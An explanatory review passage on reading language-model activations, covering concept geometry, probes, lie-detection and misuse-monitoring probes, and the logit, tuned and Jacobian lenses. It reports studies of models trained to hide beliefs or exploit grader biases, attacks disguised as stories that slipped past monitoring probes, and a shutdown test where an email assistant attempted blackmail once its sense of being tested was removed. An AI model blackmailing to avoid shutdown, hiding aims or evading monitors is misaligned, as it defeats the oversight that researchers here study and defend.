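Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female", so there are no word pairs whose vectors can be subtracted. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore give such a concept a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A category such as "mammal, bird, fish" then becomes a shape with one corner for each member.

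They also derive a rule that the step from a general concept to a more specific one should be perpendicular to the general one. Let "animal" be (1, 0), "mammal" (1, 0.5) and "bird" (1, −0.5). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 0.5), which is perpendicular to (1, 0). All three concepts have a component of 1 along the "animal" direction, so being more specific doesn't make something less of an animal. They report that the rule fits more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

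The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same shapes and right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. For example, any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle. Lee and colleagues criticise the comparison with random vectors. If we replace "animal" with a random vector r, then r is nearly perpendicular to "mammal", so the dot product (mammal − r)·r is close to minus the squared length of r. Since this product could hardly have been zero, the contrast with the real hierarchy shows little.

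Some of this geometry may also come from the training data. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces it to which words tend to appear together.

### Drawing a boundary around a concept

One can collect activation vectors for many examples of a concept and see what region they occupy, without assuming that they form a line or a curve. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits a simple shape to each concept's vectors. The shape is a cone around their average direction, wide enough to include all of them and cut off at the lengths of the shortest and longest vectors.

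With 50 examples per concept, the resulting region contained 94% of new examples on average, but we would expect about the same result for almost any set of vectors, even if they shared no meaningful concept. The region has three limits (the angle, the smallest length and the largest length). For each limit, a new example has about a 1 in 51 chance of being more extreme than all 50 earlier ones, so about 3 in 51, or 6%, should fall outside the region.

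The more informative test is whether the region excludes examples without the concept. Tang and colleagues tested equal numbers of examples with and without the concept and measured what share of those inside the region had it. A useless region would score 50%. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, regions for groups of related words scored 79%, and regions for human-labelled categories of meaning scored 57%. Regions for objects in pictures scored between 50% and 55% in several image models. These regions roughly locate a concept's vectors, but being inside one is often poor evidence that the concept is present.

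Context makes it harder to draw a good boundary. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) treats each concept as a cloud of points and finds that context moves different words in different directions, and that no single direction dominates.

### Can a curve count as several linear features?

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that "linear" always allowed for features with more than one dimension. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Olah and Jermyn argue that a feature is linear if it behaves that way under addition and scaling, however many dimensions it has. The weekday circle fits this definition because it lies in a plane, and the model can add that plane's contribution to those of other features. Engels and colleagues agree and say that their title refers only to single dimensions. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis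 in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) already includes manifolds in its statement of the hypothesis.

We can describe the circle by its two axes, as in the table of weekdays, or give every day its own direction in the plane. With the second method, Monday's vector has a reading of 1 along Monday's direction, 0.62 along Tuesday's and Sunday's, and less than zero along the rest. If we subtract 0.62 from each reading and set negative results to zero, only Monday's reading stays above zero. Sparse autoencoders tend to describe curves in the second way. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten learned features cover the 150 character counts, with one active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65, and so on. Together they reproduce the curve closely.

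So the reply is mathematically sound, but it loses much of what made the hypothesis attractive for reading vectors. If every concept is one direction, you can interpret a single reading on its own. On the weekday circle, a reading of 0.62 on the first axis means Tuesday or Sunday, and you need the second axis to decide. Similarly, you have to notice that the ten counting features belong together before you can see that the model is counting. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax".

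The broader definition is also harder to refute. Any 150 vectors lie in a space of at most 150 dimensions, so some set of linear features can always describe them. The claim is informative only if the number of dimensions is small. Lee and colleagues cite a clearer counterexample from Csordás and colleagues, who studied recurrent networks, an older design. These networks store a token's position in concentric layers, so distance from the centre matters as well as direction. Nobody seems to have shown that large transformers depend on anything similar.

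Describing the curve itself avoids the fragmentation, but someone first has to guess what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues could average the vectors for each character count because they already suspected that the model was counting characters. They warn that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is difficult for concepts with no obvious scale. *MAxBench* (2026), which compares lines, flat subspaces and curves as descriptions of concepts, could apply its curved methods only to concepts with ordered values, such as days and years, and not to unordered concepts such as animals.

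## What does a probe show about a vector?

A researcher can test whether vectors encode one particular property by training a probe on labelled examples, without mapping a whole curve or region. A high score shows that something in the vectors correlates with the property in the texts tested. It doesn't show that the model uses the property, and the score often drops sharply on new kinds of text.

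### A probe for past tense

Suppose we want to know whether a model's vectors encode that a sentence is in the past tense. We could test this in four steps:

1. Collect a few thousand sentences, half in the past tense ("She walked home.") and half in the present ("She walks home."), and label them 1 and 0.
2. Run the model on each sentence and save the activation vector at one layer and one position, such as the final full stop.
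3. Fit a logistic regression to most of the vectors.
4. Measure how often it is right on the sentences we set aside.

Logistic regression turns a vector h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate, and b is a constant. Training adjusts both to minimise the average loss. The loss is −log p for a past-tense sentence and −log(1 − p) for a present-tense one.

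For example, let w be (2, −1, 1) and b be −1. If "She walked home." has the vector (1.5, 0.2, 0.7), then w · h + b is 2.5, p is 0.92 and the loss is 0.08. If "She walks home." has the vector (0.3, 0.9, 0.1), then w · h + b is −1.2, p is 0.23 and the loss is 0.26. Each training step adds a small multiple of (label − p)h to the weights, so the examples with the largest errors change the weights most.

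Suppose the probe gets 98% of the remaining sentences right. If every past-tense verb in our collection ends in "-ed", the probe may only have learned to detect that ending. A harder test would include past-tense verbs without "-ed", such as "went", and present-tense sentences that contain an "-ed" word, such as "The tired dog sleeps."

Many studies report a probe's AUROC instead of its accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the probe ranks more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

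### Fitting coin tosses

With few enough vectors, a probe can fit any labels. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points however we label them, unless the points lie on one line. This can fail with four points, because no line separates the two labels if opposite corners of a square have the same label and neighbouring corners have different ones.

In d dimensions, a probe has d weights, w, and one constant, b. To fit d + 1 vectors, we can require w · h + b to be 1 for each vector h with one label and −1 for each vector with the other. This gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. They have a solution for every possible labelling if the vectors don't all lie in one flat (d − 1)-dimensional slice of the space.

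A probe on vectors with 4,096 coordinates can perfectly fit labels assigned by coin toss to 4,097 vectors. Thomas Cover's counting theorem implies that with 8,194 vectors, a probe can still fit half of all possible labellings. Testing on held-out vectors exposes this error, because a probe that had learned coin tosses would be right about half the time.

Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't reveal whether it relies on a cue that the training and test examples share. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie probe trained on a small Qwen model's honest and false answers about 12 facts from one field, such as geography. The probe also had an AUROC of 1.000 on science and history, so it had learned more than the 12 facts. But all the false answers came from similar prompts, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt template.

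### Control tasks

A probe can also do well on new sentences by memorising each word's usual part of speech. Most words usually have the same part of speech, so a probe that identifies the word "dog" and has learned that "dog" is a noun will usually be right. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

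They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 neurons learns random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify from it.

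Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language, because a word like "love" always has the same tag in the control task but can be a noun or a verb in real text. Pure memorising is therefore the best way to solve the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a misleading selectivity ranking, in which its own method looked the least selective on a control task although other comparisons had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Random tags take many bits to send even if a large probe can eventually learn them.

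The control task only tests for memorising, so a probe that detects "-ed" instead of past tense could still be highly selective. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that the vectors encode the property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests.

### Information the model doesn't use

David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, reduces many questions about a network to what information it contains and what information it uses (*David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Persuasion). A probe addresses only the first question. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested the second by removing a property from BERT's vectors and measuring how well the model still predicted words.

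Removing one probe's direction usually doesn't remove all the information about a property. Suppose a vector stores tense in both its first and second coordinates, a probe uses the first, and the model uses the second. If we set the first to zero, the probe fails but the model's output doesn't change, and we might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use tense. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

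Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The score is this high because the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
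| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The result for broad parts of speech is the most convincing. Removing this information lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, and accuracy recovered when the researchers gave BERT the correct tags and retrained its output layer. A probe could easily detect the ends of phrases, but removing that information didn't reduce accuracy. The test is not very informative for grammatical relations, because it removed 738 of the 768 directions, and random removal did nearly as much damage.

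These results apply only to the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The results also depend on the task. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did.

Later studies often change a property instead of erasing it, as Gupta and colleagues did with the weekday circle. A sensitive probe might read the time of day from a vector's angle on the circle, but their steering tests suggest that the model gets the time from a separate direction.

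An intervention can also supply the labels for a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes vectors from a model's written reasoning, copies them into other runs and records which lead to the correct answer. Probes then learn to predict which vectors will produce correct answers. Vectors from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a vector's position. To rule this out, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

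### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Companies would like to use probes to detect harmful requests, whose wording they can't fully predict. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the last layer's vector at the last token. On held-out requests from the training datasets, the classifiers were over 98% accurate. On two other sets of harmful requests, they never recognised more than 43.4%. One classifier for Gemma 3 27B recognised none of the requests in the first set and 1.2% in the second.

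To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased some of these versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers labelled as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A method that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the classifiers on the original datasets, usually scoring above 95%.

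This is strong evidence that these classifiers relied on wording, but their training data did little to make them learn anything else. In the tests on new datasets, the harmful training examples were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, so the classifiers may partly have learned to tell questions from instructions. Wang and colleagues also report only accuracy at a fixed threshold. A classifier could score harmful requests higher than harmless ones even if nearly all the harmful ones fall below that threshold.

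### Probes for lies

To train a lie probe, researchers need examples of a model lying, and they usually get them by telling the model to lie. The probe may then learn to detect the instruction rather than the lying. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found signs of this in four Gemma 3 models. The models answered 29% to 41% of the questions correctly even though they were told to lie. In the two models where Kumar compared these correct answers with actual lies, the probes scored at least 0.998 on both.

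The probes also transferred poorly. On the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 1.00 on similar examples, 0.46 on lies told in role-play and 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's beliefs. Changes of style, such as making the model talk like a pirate, could reduce a probe's performance to chance. But after Kumar added four styles to the training data, probes on two models averaged about 0.98 on four other styles. The signal was therefore in the vectors, and the original training data had been too narrow.

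Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single direction, because probes limited to the direction in which the vectors varied most scored only 0.61 to 0.80. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, w, and it scored at least 0.998. The lower scores show only that w isn't the direction of greatest variation. The failed transfers are better evidence against a single direction for all kinds of deception.

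*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. Four of its five probes scored above 0.95 on a new dataset that resembled the training data, because the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation). On role-played deception, where the answers differed, the best probe scored 0.706.

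von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for specific properties that earlier probes had confused with lying. In one test, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the false answers as more truthful, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39 in Llama 3.3 70B. The exception gave inverted results on other tests. These probes seem to have learned to detect disobedience, which usually goes along with dishonesty in a model trained to be honest.

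Von Klinski and colleagues also had models play characters such as flat-earthers, and compared false answers given in character with the models' normal true answers. Several probes separated the two well when only the false answers followed the character's prompt. When the true answers followed it too, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The researchers count a role-played falsehood as a lie, though other definitions may not, and the bracket test doesn't depend on this choice.

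Their own probe was trained on simple facts, including examples where the prompt demanded a wrong answer, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test and 0.976 on the role-play test. This suggests that better training data can fix some of the errors, though they designed the data with these particular errors in mind. In Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed all three of their tests for properties that can be confused with truth but scored only 0.171 on role-play, so there are probably other such properties they haven't found.

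In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested probes on lies that came from training instead of a prompt. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. One probe, based on earlier work by Apollo Research, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained lies, close to guessing. A second, which reads the vector when the model answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so part of the drop came from thresholds that no longer suited the modified models.

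A threshold error also inflated the headline result of the original Apollo study, which reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found the error in the released code, and the corrected figure was 73.2%.

Different probes may suit different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108, although this figure relies on hindsight. Such a gain is useful to an organisation that knows which kind of deception to expect.

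### Monitoring deployed models

Probes already help to monitor commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. If, for example, 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the harmless code alone.

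Using the highest score instead solves this problem but can cause false alarms, because a long prompt has many chances to contain one misleading token. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but it also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

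Even a small rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, a probe that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of everything else will raise about 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Companies can reduce this problem by using the probe as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues tested this by using a probe to classify the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the error rates were highly uncertain, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything.

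*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic tested. A linear probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a language-model classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and needed about an eighth of the computing power of a two-stage system without probes.

A high score on a test set doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor that could score 0.998 without identifying malicious content. It also cites a model that scored 0.94 at judging an agent's work but could make the agent less successful when the system acted on the model's judgements.

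### Cheap answers to known questions

A probe is often hard to beat when someone already knows what question to ask. On a vector of 4,096 numbers, it needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with eight billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion. Kramár and colleagues' best probes came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro as classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Plain probes have also generally matched or beaten probes built on sparse-autoencoder features. When probes fail on new text, that is a reason to collect more varied training data and to check which other properties go along with the label.

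Training a probe on more data for the same question won't reveal what else a vector encodes. Researchers could answer more questions by training more probes, but they would have to think of each question and find labelled examples for it. Even then, a probe can miss what the vector encodes if the question is slightly wrong, as happened when researchers probed the Othello model for black and white pieces.

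## Can the model's own vocabulary be used to read its middle layers?

A language model uses its unembedding matrix to score tokens at the last layer, and researchers can adapt this matrix to read vectors from earlier layers. These methods, called lenses, need no labelled examples and no question chosen in advance, unlike probes. In the middle and later layers, a lens can return words for concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. But those words account for only a small part of each vector, and the model also uses a lot of information that no lens has put into words.

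### The logit lens

The logit lens is the simplest of these methods. It takes an activation vector h from any layer, applies the model's final normalisation and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. ("Logits" are the scores before softmax converts them into probabilities.)

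*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, tries this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". A model probably has to identify the animal before it can continue with "eight legs". The layers shown start at layer 15, and the top tokens in the lower ones are ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The prompt doesn't contain "spider", so the lens has picked up an intermediate step.

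The logit lens often returns nonsense in earlier layers because later layers change which directions stand for the information already there, as well as adding new information. Suppose the unembedding matrix has the column (1, 0) for "river" and (0, 1) for "cheque". A middle-layer vector is (2, 0), and the remaining layers will add (−2, 2) to it, so the final vector is (0, 2) and the model predicts "cheque". If we apply the logit lens to the middle-layer vector, "river" scores 2 and "cheque" scores 0. The vector may already encode "cheque", but along a direction that the unembedding matrix associates with "river".

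### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is meant to correct this with a separate linear map for each layer. It replaces h in the formula with Ah + b, where the matrix A and the constant vector b are trained so that the lens's prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, training could produce an A that moves the first coordinate into the second.

However, this training rewards a good forecast of the output, even if the vector doesn't contain the output yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbers the layers from 0 to 100, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through the model. To answer one question with "red", the model had to think of Mars. Below layer 58, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea", and in the later layers it returned "Mars" and then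 "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards and ranked "Mars" lower. An analyst using the tuned lens would see the answer early but could easily miss that the model had thought of Mars to reach it.

In the first third of the model, the matrix A leaves vectors almost unchanged, so nearly all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens comes from b. Since b is the same for every prompt, it can improve the forecast only by favouring tokens that are common in general.

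### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who ran this comparison, proposed an alternative called the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It estimates how a small change to a middle-layer vector would change the model's final vectors. If the vectors have d coordinates, these estimates form a d × d matrix called a Jacobian. The number in row i and column j is how much coordinate i of the final vector changes per unit change in coordinate j of the middle-layer vector.

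For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a model's training data. Here t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average therefore covers words that the model might output later, as well as the next token. The lens inserts J into the earlier formula:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

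In the "cheque" example, suppose the remaining layers turn any vector (x, y) into (0, x + y). The rows of J are then (0, 0) and (1, 1), so J turns (2, 0) into (0, 2). "Cheque" now scores 2 and "river" scores 0, as they do at the last layer.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the concept with the model's use of it in that prompt. For example, a small push towards "spider" after "the animal that spins webs has" might mainly raise the score of "eight". The same push would have other side effects in other contexts, but it should often make the word "spider" more likely. Averaging over prompts keeps this common effect and dilutes the others. In the researchers' tests, an average over as few as ten prompts beat the other two lenses.

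The method also gives every token its own direction in the middle layer. If u is the token's unembedding column, the token's score before normalisation is u · (Jh), which equals (Jᵀu) · h. Jᵀu is called the token's lens vector, and it works like a probe that needs no labelled examples. For "cheque", the lens vector is (1, 1), and its dot product with h = (2, 0) is again 2.

### Counting to five

One prompt for Sonnet 4.5 was "Count to five and introspect deeply." While the model counted to five, the lists from the Jacobian lens contained "halfway" and "done", which are in neither the prompt nor the answer. Words related to introspection, such as "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness", were also near the top. In the last few layers, the lists switched to the next token of the answer.

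The lens can also show steps in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first. The number 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

For a broader comparison, the researchers assembled six kinds of prompt that each require a known intermediate concept, and checked how high each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, though only slightly better than the logit lens on two. The tuned lens did worst, and found almost none of the concepts on two kinds of prompt where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

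The developers of the Jacobian lens produced these results, using a test that measures what they designed the lens to do. The tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. In later layers, the logit lens returned much of the same content as the Jacobian lens. On the Gemma prompt in *J-Space*, the Jacobian lens returned "spiders" at layer 21, a few layers before the logit lens returned "spider". This is only an illustration, because the article tested a single prompt with a known answer.

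### Swapping a spider for an ant

A convincing list doesn't prove that the model uses the concepts in it. To test this, the researchers swapped the amounts of two lens vectors. If an activation vector contains 3 units of the "spider" vector and 1 unit of the "ant" vector, then after the swap it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. Lens vectors can overlap, so the method solves for both amounts together instead of taking two separate dot products.

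This swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Overlap between the "spider" vector and the vector for "8" probably doesn't fully explain the effect, because swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than direct swaps of the answer.

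The swaps were much less reliable for some concepts. In another test, the researchers checked whether one swap could change the answers to several questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent. This worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, none of the 48 with number words, and 76 of 192 overall. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may represent small numbers along directions other than the lens vectors for "two" or "three".

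### Assessments that the model doesn't write down

The lens can help check a model's behaviour when its output leaves out something important. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before it wrote anything, the lists contained "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the lens directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words. The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour in the test depended partly on the information they removed.

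The researchers also examined a model that others had trained to exploit known biases in an automated grader and to hide that aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even for unrelated requests such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the researchers found neither word with the logit lens. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among more ordinary words such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

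### How much of a vector the words cover

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. Either these vectors contain little that the model could put into words, or J is a poor approximation across so many later layers. One experiment suggests that something changes at this depth. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the activation vector changed smoothly with the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country's vector as the blend shifted, then jumped to the other's. The experiment didn't use the lens, so the lens didn't cause the jump. But this result doesn't show that the earlier layers contain no readable concepts.

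To measure how much of an activation vector the vocabulary can account for, the researchers rebuilt activation vectors as sums of a few lens vectors in positive amounts. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The limit on the number of lens vectors matters because a vocabulary has more tokens than a vector has coordinates, so without it the lens vectors could rebuild almost any activation vector.

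In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors were typically worth including, and each further one helped no more than a random direction. Together they explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the same number of random directions. This comparison is necessary because random directions also explain some of the variance by chance. The best 25 of 50,000 random directions in a space with 4,096 coordinates would reproduce roughly 8% of a vector.

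Lens vectors also accounted for only a small share of the variance in vectors that represent a single concept. To get each concept vector, the researchers took the activation vector after "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then rebuilt each concept vector from 16 lens vectors. The reconstructions captured a median of 6–7% of the variance, without correcting for the amount expected by chance.

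They tested what each part does by asking the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every position in the text, they swapped the chosen item for another, using the pure lens vectors, the rebuilt part or the remainder. They scaled all changes to the same size. They also ran a similar test on 90 two-step questions, where the rebuilt part contained about 10–15% of the variance.

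| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item among top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part rebuilt from lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

So a small part of the vector has most of the influence on these answers. For naming an item, this is partly built into the method, because the lens picks out the directions that make the model more likely to say a word. The two-step questions are better evidence, because the measured answer ("6") isn't the concept that was swapped in ("ant"). The rest of the vector had more effect on these questions than on naming, although mostly by changing the lens readings in later layers.

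Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, claims more than the experiments support when it says that if you ask Claude what it is thinking about, "it will tell you what's in the J-space". In one test, the researchers added a lens vector while the model read a question about injected thoughts, and the model named the vector's concept in 54% of trials.

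### Content that has no word

The remaining 90% or so of the variance may not hold 90% of the information, as *J-Space* points out, but it isn't just noise. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice tests and at judging whether a text was positive or negative barely changed, and most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed little. Much of the model's routine work therefore seems to depend on content outside the lists.

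One example is the character count that Claude uses to decide where to break a line. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with a fixed line width. When they asked it to continue the passage, it broke the lines correctly, but the lens's lists contained no numbers. A swap that would have turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46" and number words appeared in the lists at twenty positions. The same swap now changed the answer to "65". The model had access to the count in both cases, but the count was in a form the lens could read only when the researchers asked for it directly.

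A missing word is therefore weak evidence that a vector lacks the information. A past-tense sentence also shifted a tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The probe read only the part of the vector outside the J-space.

A word can also appear in the lists when it doesn't describe the text. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, another programming language. "Python" rose sharply in the lists, but the output of a probe for real Python code hardly changed. An analyst who had only the lists couldn't tell whether the model had identified the language or was following the instruction to imagine it.

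Some of what the lens misses is bookkeeping with no obvious name. The researchers compared the lens vectors with features from a learned dictionary, excluding features that only promote the next token. At any layer, at most about 15% of the features lined up with a small number of words. The rest included one for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation and one for section headings in papers. A person can describe these in a phrase, but there is probably little reason for the model to put them into words.

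### Single tokens and small changes

The lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, so it returns longer words and phrases only in pieces. In the blackmail test it returned "black", and for "photosynthesis" it returned "phot". To avoid this, the researchers built another version, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that ended just before the word would appear. The researchers then averaged the vectors at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for all other words, and corrected for how the coordinates vary together.

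The template lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", and it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. A further version, the oracle lens, uses a model trained to suggest short phrases, so it is closer to methods that describe vectors in full sentences.

Even when the lens returns whole words, they don't show how the concepts fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that a spider has eight legs, or that there are eight spiders. A returned word may also reflect a related concept rather than its own. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also returned "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read a list of 80 words from one category, the lens returned nearly all of them after the first few items, including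 words the model hadn't read yet. When the words in a list were unrelated, the lens returned only about six of the words already read at a time.

The Jacobian also measures only first-order effects, meaning the effects of very small changes. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(x − 1), where x is the reading along some direction and is usually close to 0. A small change to x has no effect there, so this neuron contributes nothing to the Jacobian. But if x rose to 3, the neuron would output 2. Averaging over many contexts can also hide a direction that matters only in rare ones. The researchers couldn't interpret some lists at all, and they don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognise.

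### Outside commentary and open models

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the study. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call isolating the J-space an important step for interpretability, whatever its relation to consciousness. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suspect that the figure of 25 active concepts is too high, because several tokens often describe the same object or scene. The experiment with unrelated words supports them, since only one or two of the words appeared at a time at any single layer. The commentators also discuss whether such a system could be conscious, which these experiments can't settle.

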